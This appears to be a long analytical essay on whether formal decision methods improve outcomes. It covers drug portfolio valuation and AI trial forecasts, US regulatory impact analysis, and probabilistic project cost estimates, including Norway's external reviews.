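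In 2018 the company reported that its success rate from the choice of a candidate drug to the completion of phase III had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. The researchers were all company employees and shareholders.

The case is weak evidence for formal valuation, because four of the five criteria concern biology and medicine and none requires the company to calculate an expected value. The criteria mostly help a company learn more about a drug before it pays for a large trial. A company could adopt them without portfolio analysis, or adopt portfolio analysis without them, since portfolio analysis divides the budget based on whatever the company already knows.

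AstraZeneca made many other changes at about the same time. Scrip's *AstraZeneca's Pangalos On How He Turned Around R&D Productivity* describes how Menelas Pangalos took over early research in 2010, began a "root and branch reform" and spent less. *Six decades of evidence*, a review of why drugs fail, points out that the company changed how it validated targets, modeled doses, selected patients and tested safety, so the overall rise doesn't show how much any one change contributed.

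If lower spending meant fewer projects, that alone could have raised the success rate. Suppose a company has 100 candidate drugs, of which four would succeed. It drops the 60 that look weakest, including one of the four. Its success rate rises from 4% to 7.5%, but it ends up with three drugs instead of four. Whether the company is better off depends on what it does with the money it saved.

The short period is also a problem. Ding and colleagues put development times at 4 to 16 years, so few drugs chosen after the reform could have finished phase III by 2016. The success rate therefore has to combine results from different drugs at different stages, and most of the drugs that finished phase III in those years must have been chosen under the old system. Because the overall rate multiplies the rates at each stage, moderate gains at each stage also produce a large overall gain. With four stages,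 one before human trials and three after, raising the success rate at each stage from 45% to 66% raises the overall rate from 4% to 19%.

### A before-and-after comparison without a control group

AstraZeneca's drugs failed less often in the later period, but crediting the reform requires knowing what the failure rate would have been without it. A control group of similar companies that had not reformed would help to estimate that rate.

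AstraZeneca's productivity was below the industry average before the reform, so some recovery was likely even without it, as with the struggling companies that adopted new capital budgeting methods. But earlier bad luck can't easily explain the whole rise. If the industry's average success rate was 8% and half of AstraZeneca's shortfall was bad luck, its rate would have recovered only to about 6%.

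A general improvement in drug development probably doesn't explain AstraZeneca's gains either. Beasley (2026) reports in *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* that only about 12% of drug candidates win approval, a rate that has changed little in decades. That rate doesn't cover exactly the same stages as AstraZeneca's, but it should have risen noticeably if the whole industry had improved as much as AstraZeneca did.

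Chance is harder to rule out when the numbers are small. Two successes among 50 drugs in the first period and three among 16 in the second would also give rates of 4% and 19%, but chance alone would produce a rise that large about 9% of the time. With 100 drugs in each period, chance would almost never produce such a rise.

It is therefore reasonable to think that something AstraZeneca did improved its success rate, but the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the criteria, the new management or the smaller budget. It might have shown this if the company had introduced the criteria in, say, cancer research two years before heart disease, while making its other changes everywhere at once. The result also may not apply to riskier research. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) notes that the data cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug.

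### The accuracy of the estimates

Companies often start with the industry's past success rate for a given phase and disease, then adjust it for the particular drug. The adjustment is a matter of judgment, so teams may make it differently.

The scientists who lead clinical trials are not good at predicting the trials' outcomes. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compared their forecasts with what happened.

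| Event | Average forecast | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Trial meets its main goal | 59.6% | 43.3% |
| Trial recruits enough patients | 78.8% | 42.7% |
| Trial closes on time | 72.2% | 13.4% |

The study measured the forecasts' accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, and the investigators also scored 0.25 on the trials' main goals. But when a trial that met its main goal was compared with one that didn't, the investigators had given the successful trial the higher probability 77% of the time.

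For a company with a fixed budget, differences in how much teams exaggerate matter more than the average exaggeration. If all four teams in the earlier example overstated their chances by the same proportion, the projects would stay in the same order and the company would still fund B, C and D. It would expect too much from them, and if its budget could grow, it would fund too many projects. The order changes when some teams exaggerate more than others. SmithKline Beecham tried to solve this problem by having outsiders do the valuations.

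The optimism begins before human trials. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, experts predicted whether five laboratory findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the experiments. All five failed, but among forecasts that favored either outcome, only 39% favored failure. Without any successful replications, the study can't show whether the experts would have recognized a sound finding, and they probably look worse than they would have with a more varied set.

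Eli Lilly has tried to do better with a standing panel that assesses its projects' probability of success. *Probability Assessments to Support Portfolio Management at Eli Lilly* (Persinger and Andersen, 2025) describes the panel's approach and an evaluation of 26 years of its assessments. SDG, a consultancy that advises companies on such methods, calls the results "head-and-shoulders above those of most business forecasters" in *Toward Superforecasting®*, but gives no figures there. Even perfectly accurate assessments wouldn't show that the panel changed which drugs Lilly funded.

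Sales may be even harder to predict than trial results. Timmerman Report's *What If You Can't Pick Winners in R&D* (2024) recounts how companies overlooked some of the most successful drugs of recent decades. Merck did not know it was acquiring the future cancer blockbuster Keytruda when it bought Schering-Plough. When Millennium bought the company developing what became the cancer drug Velcade, it assigned no value to that program.

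These examples come from a list of successful drugs, so they can't show how often the skeptics were wrong. For every Keytruda, companies may have correctly ignored a hundred other drugs. But returns in the industry are so uneven that missing a few successful drugs can outweigh many good decisions. In the example, if project D would earn 3,000 instead of 300, missing it would cost the company more than the other three projects are worth together.

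### Projects that continue too long

The project's value in the first example depended on the company stopping drugs that failed phase II. If the company instead takes half of those drugs into phase III, where they all fail, it spends 200 on a useless trial in 32% of cases, and the project's expected value falls from 118 to 54. The original analysis could therefore put the project's value at more than twice the true figure even if every number in it were correct.

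Drug companies pay for many phase III trials that fail. Ding and colleagues cite a study that found 132 phase III failures between 1994 and 2004, including 19 at Pfizer. Approving most of these trials was not necessarily a mistake, since a drug with a 60% chance of success in phase III still has a 40% chance of failing. To identify the mistakes, a researcher would have to know what the company knew when it approved each trial.

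Bio-IT World reports that AstraZeneca's review often traced failures, even late in a project, to a lack of confidence in the underlying biology, and that the reviewers drew stark conclusions about how the company's culture influenced which drugs advanced. A scientist who has worked on a drug for years has reasons to ask for one more trial, and a manager who rewards teams for moving drugs forward will get more drugs in the next phase, whatever their quality. SmithKline Beecham's requirement that every team propose a way to close its own project addresses this directly, because the panel always had a plan for stopping to consider.

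### Better estimates or simple ranking?

Companies with limited time could refine their estimates of each project's value, or just rank projects using rough estimates. In 2004 Keisler compared these strategies on simulated portfolios. In some simulations the company had only rough estimates, and in others it analyzed the projects more fully. It then funded projects in order of expected value per dollar, or funded all projects above a set threshold. Keisler compared each strategy with funding projects at random.

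Ranking projects with rough estimates often added more value than the later, more expensive step of refining those estimates. Shortcuts, such as using thresholds or analyzing only some projects in detail, were useful but not reliably.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose that all projects cost the same, that their true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $100 million, and that the company can fund half of them. If the correlation between its estimates and the true values is r, then choosing the half with the highest estimates improves on random choice by

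Gain per funded project ≈ r × $80 million

Rough estimates with a correlation of 0.7 gain $56 million per project. Refining them until the correlation is 0.9 adds only another $16 million.

However, no real company funds drugs at random. If managers' intuition has a correlation of 0.6 with true value, they gain $48 million over random selection without any analysis. Ranking by rough estimates then adds $8 million and refining the estimates adds $16 million, so refinement becomes the more valuable step. Whether a company should invest in better estimates or stricter ranking therefore depends on how well it was already choosing.

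The value of the analysis also depends on what the company does with the results. *Components of Portfolio Value of Information* separates the value of ranking projects better from the value of excluding bad ones, and identifies conditions under which ranking matters most. Intuitively, ranking is important when the company can't afford every good project. If it can afford them all, it only needs to know which projects are worth less than they cost.

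### Machine predictions

Some companies now use AI to predict which trials will succeed. Past trials are a poor test of such systems, because the model may have been trained on the results. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, gave four language models the records of 675 phase III cancer trials and asked how likely each trial was to be completed. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, gave a completed trial a higher probability than a stopped one 92% of the time.

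Much of that performance did not come from judging the trials' designs. The public registry replaces a trial's planned number of patients with the actual number, which is low if the trial stopped early. The ratio of actual to planned patients alone separated completed from stopped trials 76% of the time. The models could also identify many of the trials from the design alone, supplying the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of all the trials.

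Fezzi then removed the patient numbers and tested the models on 136 other trials whose final status appeared in the registry only after December 2025, when GPT-5.5's training data ended. The models ranked these trials correctly 57% to 72% of the time. Claude did best. Its training data ran to June 2026, but its lead over GPT-5.5 was larger on the trials that ended after that date, so memory probably doesn't explain the lead. The models have some skill at predicting whether a trial will be completed, but this is different from predicting whether a drug works, since only 16% of the stopped trials in the full dataset were recorded as stopped for lack of efficacy.

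Predictions made before the results avoid the problem of memory. In July 2026 the Danish company BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials. It had simulated a trial of del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy, and predicted little benefit. Novartis's chief executive expected the drug's sales to peak at $5 billion a year. The trial failed in September, and Novartis's shares fell 11%. According to Beasley, five of six such forecasts were correct, though someone tossing a coin would get at least five right about 11% of the time.

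According to Beasley, AI firms say that drug companies use simulations to choose research programs and value possible acquisitions. Formation Bio, which buys and develops drugs, has built a system for its own choices. In *Introducing Delphi*, the company explains that groups of AI agents gather evidence on a drug's biology, safety and trial design, and another agent combines it into a probability that the trial will meet its main goal. Formation Bio stores each prediction before the result is known and can't alter it afterwards.

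These records could eventually show whether Delphi is calibrated. Formation Bio describes individual successes and a case where the system gave too much weight to other people's skepticism, but it gives no overall accuracy rate. The company uses the scores when deciding which drugs to buy. It could find out whether the scores change its offers by recording what its staff would pay for each drug before they see its score.

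## Whether regulatory impact analysis changes and improves regulation

Since 1981, US agencies have had to estimate the costs and benefits of their most expensive regulations before adopting them. This estimate is called a regulatory impact analysis. People who say it works may mean that agencies do it competently, that it changes the rules, or that the changes make the rules better. Each of these claims can be true while the next is false, as with the four links between an analysis and a better result.

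### What agencies have to do

President Reagan's 1981 executive order applied to major rules, mainly those with an effect on the economy of at least $100 million a year. For each rule, the agency had to describe the costs, the benefits and any cheaper way to reach the same goal, then choose the option with the greatest net benefits (benefits minus costs) as far as the law allowed. The president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews the analysis and can ask for changes. President Clinton's 1993 order softened the test, so that benefits only have to justify costs.

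The law often limits how far an agency can act on an analysis. *EPA's Use of Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Clark 1987) reviewed the 15 analyses of major rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prepared in the first five years. The agency could take full account of the results for only six. For example, the Clean Air Act mentions only public health as a basis for setting the main air quality standards.

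Clark, writing for the EPA, nevertheless claims a return of 1,000 to 1, because the analyses cost about $10 million and helped to improve regulations by more than $10 billion. Nearly all of the gain came from two rules, one that took lead out of gasoline ($6.7 billion) and one on used oil ($3.6 billion). Like Kodak's billion dollars, these gains are differences between estimates, and Clark acknowledges that the analyses were not the only cause of the changes.

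### The quality of the analyses

*Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2008) compares two scorecards that record what official analyses contain. One covers 74 American analyses of environmental rules, and the other covers 70 European Commission impact assessments.

| The analysis gives | United States | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| A best estimate of total costs | 65% | 19% |
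| A best estimate of total benefits | 22% | 13% |
| A best estimate of net benefits | 12% | 13% |
| A range for net benefits | 20% | 4% |

Different people scored the two sets by different standards, so small gaps between the columns mean little. But most of these analyses didn't estimate net benefits, and an official needs that estimate to choose the option that maximizes them.

Some gaps are excusable because nobody knows how to value certain benefits in money, but others are harder to excuse. Eleven American analyses gave no cost for any alternative, although the agency had already built the models it needed to calculate one. Two estimated how many lives a rule would save but never multiplied that number by the dollar value economists use for a life saved. Practice didn't seem to make the analyses more complete. American analyses included an average of 30.0 of the scorecard's 76 items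 up to 1990 and 30.5 afterwards.

A later scorecard, *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008*, graded how well agencies did each part of the analysis, not just whether they did it. The average score was 27 out of 60, and individual analyses ranged from 7 to 43. Analyses of rules about how the government spends money averaged 17.

An analysis can score well on such scorecards even if its numbers are wrong, because the graders didn't recalculate them. An incomplete analysis can also be useful. The EPA's study of used oil did not put a dollar value on the health benefits, but according to Clark it pointed to a rule that was cheaper and safer.

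### Lead in gasoline

The best example of an analysis changing a decision is the American rule on lead in gasoline. When the Reagan administration took office in 1981, it planned to eliminate the existing limits. A first analysis found that the benefits of reducing lead greatly exceeded the costs, so the Environmental Protection Agency quickly organized a more detailed one. The table shows the main figures from the detailed analysis, as reported by Hahn and Tetlock, in billions of 1983 dollars.

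| Effect of a tighter limit | Value |
|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in adults | 18 |
| Less wear on exhaust systems and spark plugs, and fewer oil changes | 3 |
| Less medical treatment and remedial education for children | 2 |
| Less pollution from cars damaged by leaded fuel | 0.6 |
| Cost to refiners | −2 |

Hahn and Tetlock put the net benefits at $4 billion to $20 billion over four years. Leaving out the effect on adults' blood pressure gives roughly the low end (3 + 2 + 0.6 − 2 = 3.6, in billions). An official could therefore reject the largest benefit in the analysis and still conclude that the limit should be tighter.

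The analysis also improved the rule's design. Refiners could trade the right to add lead, and the model showed that letting them save unused rights for later would cut costs by another $200 million.

Unusually, it is fairly clear what the administration would have chosen without the analysis, because it first intended the opposite of what it eventually did. Christopher DeMuth, who ran the review at OMB, later said that "a very fine piece of analysis persuaded everyone" that lead was more harmful than they had thought. It is less clear how much the economics contributed, because the medical evidence might have persuaded the same officials without a dollar total.

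### Do analyses usually change rules?

The lead rule is a famous but unusual case. Scott Farrow's *Improving Regulatory Performance* (2000) looked for a general effect in 69 rules that agencies proposed between 1967 and 1991. If White House review screens out inefficient rules, the rejected rules should cost much more per life saved than the accepted ones, but they cost only slightly more. The final rules were also no more cost-effective than the proposed ones, and cost per life saved did not fall over time.

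However, Farrow could have missed a substantial effect, because costs per life saved vary enormously. Among 79 final rules that Hahn and Tetlock describe, they range from $100,000 for childproof lighters to more than $100 billion for a rule on solid waste. If costs typically differ from the average by a factor of ten in either direction, and the government rejected a fifth of the 69 rules, the rejected rules would have to cost about seven times as much per life saved as the others for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Farrow also studied rules only after agencies had formally proposed them, and so would have missed any changes economists made before that.

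The economists themselves are more positive. Richard Morgenstern, a former director of the EPA's Office of Policy Analysis, edited *Economic Analysis at EPA* (1997), a collection of twelve cases written mostly by people who had worked on the analyses. They all thought the analysis had improved the rule, and they reported lower costs in all twelve cases and higher benefits in five.

Economists have a reason to think their own work was useful, and the twelve cases were not a random sample. But some contributors admitted that the analysis had mostly settled details, such as how strict a rule should be, and had rarely led the agency to consider a completely different solution.

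These reports are compatible with Farrow's results. If an analysis cuts the cost of a rule from $500 million a year to $450 million, it saves about 70 times what a typical analysis costs. But the cost per life saved falls by 10%, which would be too small to detect in data where some rules cost a million times as much per life saved as others.

The influence of economic analysis also seems to differ greatly between agencies. In *The Influence of Regulatory Economists in Federal Health and Safety Agencies* (Williams 2008), senior economists used a scale of 1 to 10 to rate its influence on their agency's rules. The ratings averaged about 5 and ranged from 2 to 10. Williams, who spent more than 25 years as a government economist, recalls that many decision makers saw an analysis only as a way to support a decision and get it past OMB.

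Officials can also adjust an analysis to suit a policy. In an article for the magazine Resources, Morgenstern describes how the EPA calculated the harm from carbon dioxide when the first Trump administration repealed a climate rule. The agency counted only harm within the United States and added a scenario with a higher discount rate. Together, these changes cut the estimated harm per ton by at least 85%. Economists disagree about both assumptions, but in this case the administration seems to have chosen the policy before the assumptions.

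In the 2008 scorecard, about 20% of proposed rules showed signs that the analysis had influenced a significant decision, and more than 40% showed no sign that the agency had used it at all. Researchers can't rely only on what agencies say about their use of analysis, because an agency may exaggerate it to make a rule look well founded, or play it down because a court can examine an analysis that the agency relied on. *Improvements in SEC Economic Analysis since Business Roundtable* (Ellig 2016) reports that the EPA maintained that its own estimate of $9.6 billion a year in costs had played no role in its decision to regulate hazardous pollution from power plants. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency for ignoring costs.

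### Predicted and actual effects

An influential analysis can make a rule worse if its numbers are badly wrong. Several researchers have therefore compared agencies' predictions with what happened after the rules took effect.

Hahn and Tetlock describe two comparisons of agencies' predictions with actual results. In 2000 Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson studied 28 rules and found that agencies had often overestimated the costs, and perhaps the benefits too. This can happen when companies find cheaper ways to comply than expected, or when agencies assume that every company will obey. In 2005 OMB studied 47 rules and found that agencies had overestimated benefits much more often than they had underestimated them, but had overestimated costs only slightly more often than they had underestimated them. Benefits therefore tended to be lower, relative to costs, than the agencies had predicted.

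Small changes in the list of rules can drastically change that result, according to Hahn and Tetlock's account of *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (Harrington 2006), which reviewed OMB's comparison. The 47 rules were not a random sample, and some of the errors were huge. For a 1977 rule on a pesticide used on grapes, the EPA overestimated the cost by a factor of 20. Even if agencies had predicted the cost of the other 46 rules perfectly, that one rule would make the average prediction look 40% too high.

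Counting the errors instead of averaging them doesn't solve the problem if the split is close. If a sample has 20 overestimates and 15 underestimates, replacing three overestimated rules with three underestimated ones would reverse the result.

Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, brings together 34 newer comparisons and finds a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. Among the eight federal rules with comparable cost figures, the prediction was too high for six and too low for two, and none of the predictions was within 25%. Eight coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time, so these cases don't establish a bias, but they do show that the errors are large. For the renewable fuels rule, the market price of fuel credits, which is an upper limit on the cost of complying, rose as much as 1,400% above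 the EPA's estimate. Another study found that an egg safety rule had no detectable effect on *Salmonella* illness.

A large error in estimating a rule's benefits doesn't always lead to a bad decision. An agency overestimated the benefits of a 1987 formaldehyde rule at least tenfold. If the EPA had overestimated tenfold the benefits of reducing lead in gasoline, the true benefits would still have slightly exceeded the costs.

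Such checks are also rare. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) draws on studies of the actual costs of 13 significant EPA rules. Morgenstern estimates in *Resources* that the agency has prepared more than 150 analyses of major rules since 1981.

None of these comparisons shows what the rule would have been without the analysis. Graham, Noe and Branch tried to show improvement more directly by pointing out that the average ratio of benefits to costs for major rules rose from about 5 to about 13 under President George W. Bush. Hahn and Tetlock object that the calculation leaves out rules whose benefits nobody had estimated in dollars, and that the groundwork for one of the best rules dated from the Clinton years. They also note that the ratio depends on the opportunities available. A government that achieves $50 billion of a possible $100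 billion in net benefits has done more good than one that achieves all of a possible $20 billion, but it hasn't necessarily made better choices among the rules open to it.

### Three defenses of the analysis

Hahn and Tetlock conclude that economic analysis has "hardly been an overwhelming success" and find no strong evidence that it has had a significant general effect. By the agencies' own figures, the costs of 14 of the 95 major rules adopted between 1995 and 2005 probably exceeded their benefits. Hahn (2010), in *An Evaluation of Government Efforts to Improve Regulatory Decision Making*, still calls the relationship between analysis and decisions "tenuous". Hahn and Tetlock nevertheless want governments to do more economic analysis.

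Defenders of regulatory impact analysis argue first that an effect would be hard to detect even if it existed. The wide variation in Farrow's data shows that this is true, but weak tests are not evidence that the analysis works. A 2006 article published by the Cato Institute pointed out that no conclusive study had compared the net benefits of rules issued before and after the 1981 order.

Hahn and Tetlock's second reason is deterrence. An agency that expects economists to examine its proposals may never put forward its worst ideas, and no study of published rules would include them. They suggest that deterrence could be the most important function of the analysis.

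If review had deterred agencies from proposing the least efficient rules after 1981, the cost per life saved should have fallen, and very expensive rules should have become rarer. Farrow found no fall, and costs in the set of 79 rules varied more in the 19 years after 1986 than in the 19 years before. Strong deterrence therefore looks unlikely, but weaker deterrence remains possible. Agencies may have adopted the cheapest ways to save lives first, in which case costs would have risen even more without review.

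Some agencies also seem to give their staff little reason to drop a bad idea. One economist told Williams that "success is putting out 10 regulations a year". The burden of an analysis can discourage good proposals as well as bad ones. To measure deterrence, a researcher would need agencies' internal records of dropped ideas and estimates of what those rules would have achieved.

The third defense is that analysis is cheap. Hahn and Tetlock estimate that it costs about $720,000 to analyze and review a major rule, or $72 million a year for 100 rules. The major rules of the decade to 2006 cost the economy a little over $40 billion a year, so each year's new rules added roughly $4 billion to that annual cost. If analysis made those new rules 2% cheaper without reducing their benefits, it would save $80 million a year and pay for itself within a year.

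This is the strongest of the three arguments, but the estimate leaves out the cost of delay. OMB took an average of 56 days to review a rule in 2006. If a rule has net benefits of $1 billion a year, postponing it for 56 days costs about $150 million, twice the yearly cost of all the analyses. However, delaying a harmful rule saves money, and agencies can do some other work while they wait.

Hahn and Tetlock believe that analysis adds at least $1 billion a year to the net benefits of many rules, though they say they can't prove it. Besides lead, their example is a program that let power plants trade permits to emit sulfur dioxide. That example now looks weaker. According to one of the studies in Morgenstern's 2018 review, trading did several billion dollars more damage to health in 2002 than if each plant had kept to its own allocation. An analysis of total emissions alone would not have shown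 this extra damage, which occurred because permits moved from plants in the West to plants in the East, where more people breathed the pollution.

### When courts demanded better analysis

Most organizations choose how much analysis to do, so differences in their results may have other causes. Judges, however, forced the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to do more. Between 2005 and 2011, a federal appeals court ruled against three SEC regulations, partly because of poor economic analysis. The 2011 ruling struck down a rule that would have made it easier for shareholders to nominate company directors. One of the judges' objections was that the SEC had not estimated what the rule would cost companies.

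The SEC issued new guidance to its staff in 2012. The number of its financial economists with doctorates rose from 30 in 2011 to 73 in 2015. Ellig compared seven SEC rules from before the guidance with seven from after it, and with 130 rules from agencies already subject to White House review.

| Average score | SEC before | SEC after | Other agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the analysis (out of 20) | 4.4 | 8.3 | 10.7 |
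| Stated use of the analysis (out of 5) | 1.6 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Attention to net benefits in the decision (out of 5) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.4 |

An increase in quality this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The later rules were longer and attracted more public comment, but the increase remained after Ellig adjusted for these and other differences. One person scored all 14 SEC rules, and knowing which ones came after the rulings could have influenced the scores.

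The courts probably made the SEC do better analysis. The evidence that its decisions then changed is weaker, because Ellig could score only what the commission wrote about its use of analysis. An agency that has just lost in court for ignoring economics has good reason to mention economics more often, even if its decisions stay the same.

A 2014 rule on money market funds gives better evidence that analysis influences regulation. These funds traditionally bought and sold their shares at a fixed price of $1, so investors treat them almost like bank accounts. If a fund's assets are worth less than $1 per share, investors who leave early get the full dollar and those who stay bear the loss. In 2012, the SEC's economists showed that reforms already in place would not have prevented a fund's collapse in the 2008 crisis. The 2014 rule required funds that serve institutions and hold company debt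 to let their share price vary. It exempted funds that hold government debt, because money tends to flow into those during a crisis.

This analysis earned 13 points for quality, the highest score of the 14, and full marks for stated use. The rule also allowed funds to charge fees or temporarily block withdrawals in a crisis. When markets fell in March 2020, investors rushed to withdraw from the funds that held company debt. At least one part of the rule apparently made the problem worse, and in 2023 the SEC removed the power to block withdrawals, partly because the threat of a block may have encouraged investors to leave early.

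### Changes since 2023

American presidents have recently changed which rules need the fullest analysis and what agencies do with the results. In 2023 President Biden raised the main threshold from $100 million a year to $200 million, and President Trump reversed this in January 2025. That same month, Trump ordered agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for every new one they propose, and to limit the total cost of new rules. Such a limit doesn't count benefits, so the rule on lead in gasoline would use up $2 billion of it regardless of its health benefits.

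Other governments have also made impact analysis a routine requirement. In its latest review of regulatory policy, published in 2025, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, scores governments on how systematically they do these analyses, on their methods and openness, and on who checks the work. A government can score well on all of these even if its analyses don't change any rules.

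In February 2025, another Trump order extended White House review to the SEC and other independent agencies, which earlier presidents had exempted. Researchers could compare these agencies' rules before and after the order with those of agencies that have faced review since 1981. But many of the independent agencies also got new leaders with different goals in 2025, so review may explain little of any change in their rules.

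## Probabilistic cost and schedule estimates and project overruns

Governments and companies use probabilistic estimates of project costs to predict costs accurately, keep projects within budget and choose better projects. A method can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. These estimates are easier to check than an agency's estimates of a regulation's effects, because the final cost of a road or a spacecraft is much easier to observe than what a regulation achieved.

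Suppose a government estimates that each of three bridges will cost $100 million, and they end up costing $90 million, $110 million and $130 million. Two of the three overrun, and the estimates are off by an average of about $17 million. If the government had budgeted $150 million for each bridge, none would have overrun, but the figures would have been off by an average of $40 million. The unspent $120 million could have paid for another bridge. An official might also have rejected the first bridge if it was worth $140 million, less than its budget, even though it would have cost only $90 million.

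### Adding up the parts

An estimator usually breaks a project into items such as steel, pumps and labor, and gives each item a range of possible costs. A Monte Carlo simulation then produces a distribution for the total. If the simulation draws each item's cost independently, high costs for some items mostly cancel low costs for others, and the total hardly varies.

In real projects, costs tend to rise together. A construction boom raises both wages and steel prices, and an inexperienced manager can delay every task. Oglend, Osmundsen and Lorentzen found that unexpected changes in economic activity were the pivotal factor in the overruns they studied.

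Suppose a project has n items with the same expected cost. Let s be the standard deviation of each item as a share of its expected cost, and ρ the correlation between every pair of items. The standard deviation of the total, as a share of the expected total, is

s × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

If an estimate has 100 items of equal expected cost, each with a standard deviation of 30%, the total has a standard deviation of 3% when the items are independent and about 17% when every pair has a correlation of 0.3.

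| Number of items | Independent | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 16.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 16.5% |

Kujawski, Alvaro and Edwards warn in *Incorporating Psychological Influences in Probabilistic Cost Analysis* that an analyst who ignores the correlation between items' costs can make a project look as safe as he likes by dividing it into more items. For a project of 100 items, a team that wants an 85% chance of staying within budget would add about 3% to its estimate as contingency for uncertain items if it treated their costs as independent. If the correlation is really 0.3, that budget gives only a 57% chance, and the team should have added 17%.

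Simulations also usually assume that money saved on one item is available for another. Kujawski and colleagues think it rarely is, and cite the rule "Money Allocated Is Money Spent". If each of the 100 items has a budget equal to its expected cost, and its manager always spends at least that much, the project will on average cost about 12% more than expected, even though every estimate was unbiased.

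Some risks are not tied to any item in a cost estimate. The estimate for a factory may have sensible ranges for concrete and pipes but leave out a water treatment plant because nobody has realized that the factory needs one. AACE International (2022), an association of cost engineers, therefore recommends simulating item ranges only when a project is well defined, has little complexity and uses no new technology. It also advises against relying on this method alone when a project faces significant risks specific to that project.

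### Simulation in industrial projects

Companies often simulate project costs, but this doesn't seem to have made their estimates much more reliable. Munshi's *Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis* summarizes the records of Independent Project Analysis (IPA), a consultancy that studies completed industrial projects. About 60% of projects over $20 million approved in the past decade used Monte Carlo simulation to set their contingency, compared with 37% of smaller projects.

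Most companies expect a project's final cost to be within 10% of the estimate they used to approve it. In IPA's data, 80% of projects finished between 17% under and 42% over that estimate, even though it included contingency. Schedules were no better, with 80% of projects finishing between 4% early and 55% late. These ranges include projects that didn't use simulation, so they don't show how well simulation works.

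More usefully, Munshi compares projects that used simulation with projects that didn't. Poorly defined projects overran more, so a method that measured risk well would have given them more contingency. But at every level of definition, teams that ran simulations set aside about the same contingency as teams that didn't. If this is right, the simulations can't have made budgets more realistic. Munshi says most teams invent the ranges they enter into the simulation instead of taking them from past projects, which would let a team arrive at whatever contingency is customary.

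IPA sells a rival method that predicts contingency from the records of past projects, and Munshi's article promotes it. The article also doesn't report how many projects it compared or how similar the two groups were in other ways. Its explanation is still plausible, because a simulation of item costs can't account for work that nobody has listed.

### Norway's external reviews

Norway has one of the longest records of budgeting by probability. After a series of scandals over public projects in the 1980s and 1990s, a working group found overruns in eight of the 11 projects it studied. Since 2000, external consultants have reviewed almost every large government project before parliament votes to fund it. The threshold for review was 500 million kroner (about €60 million) until 2011, when it rose to 750 million.

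The finance ministry chooses the consultants, who can't have worked on the project before. They estimate the project's P50 and P85, the costs it has a 50% and an 85% chance of not exceeding. Parliament normally sets the budget slightly below the P85, but the agency in charge needs its ministry's consent to spend more than about the P50. This makes it harder for the agency to treat the reserve as money to spend.

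*The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns* (Odeck, Welde and Volden, 2015) reports that 32 of the first 40 completed projects stayed within budget. If the budgets had been calibrated P85s, each with an 85% chance of being sufficient, about 34 projects would be expected to stay within budget, and chance alone would produce 32 or fewer about a quarter of the time.

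A larger sample fits calibrated P85 estimates less well. *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (Welde and Klakegg, 2022) found that about 25% of 96 projects overran, or about 24 projects. Calibrated P85s would lead to about 14 overruns, and if projects overran independently, the probability of 24 or more would be below 1%. Part of the gap arises because parliament sets budgets a little below the P85. If the typical budget was a P80, about 19 projects should have overrun, and 24 would not be surprising.

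Klakegg (2025), in *State of Norwegian Projects*, also compares final costs with the P50.

| Final cost | Calibrated estimates | Norwegian projects |
|---|---|---|
| Below P50 | 50% | 41% |
| Between P50 and the budget | 35% | 33% |
| Above the budget | 15% | 26% |

On average, projects cost 4.4% more than the P50. This isn't necessarily a sign of bias, because a few very expensive projects can pull the average above the median. *Conducting a Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis*, a guide from the US Government Accountability Office, says the average is usually higher. The Norwegian estimates were slightly too low on average, but they were much better calibrated than the production forecasts for Norwegian oil fields.

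Schedules have been less reliable than budgets. Welde and Engebø (2024), in *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects*, found that 111 projects finished, on average, 5% under budget but ten months late. Only about a third met both their cost and schedule targets. Welde and Engebø also warn that some large projects still under construction are having trouble with both.

### Did the reviews make estimates more accurate?

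To find out what the reform changed, Odeck and colleagues compared large road projects from before and after it.

| Large road projects | Estimated before 2000 | Estimated since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 18 | 22 |
| Share over budget | 72% | 27% |
| Average difference from budget | +13% | −11% |
| Standard deviation of the difference | 21.5 points | 17.2 points |

Overruns became much rarer, and the change is too large to be due to chance. The average overrun on projects under 50 million kroner stayed at about 11%, so a general improvement in road building doesn't explain the change either. Projects above 100 million kroner but too small for review also seem to have improved. Odeck and colleagues think the reform influenced these projects indirectly, but some other change in how the road authority ran large projects could have had the same effect.

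Judged as P85 estimates, the road authority's budgets were still slightly too small after the reform. Odeck and colleagues conclude that the reform did not make the estimates more accurate, because the authority went from setting them too low to setting them too high. But the estimates in their comparison are P85s, which should be higher than the average final cost. With a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, final costs should average about 18% below a calibrated P85. They averaged only 11% below, so 27% of the projects overran instead of 15%.

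The consultants' estimates were only 3% above final costs on average, and Odeck and colleagues call them more accurate than the authority's. But if the consultants' estimates were also meant to be P85s, they were worse for being closer to final costs, because more than 15% of projects would probably have exceeded them.

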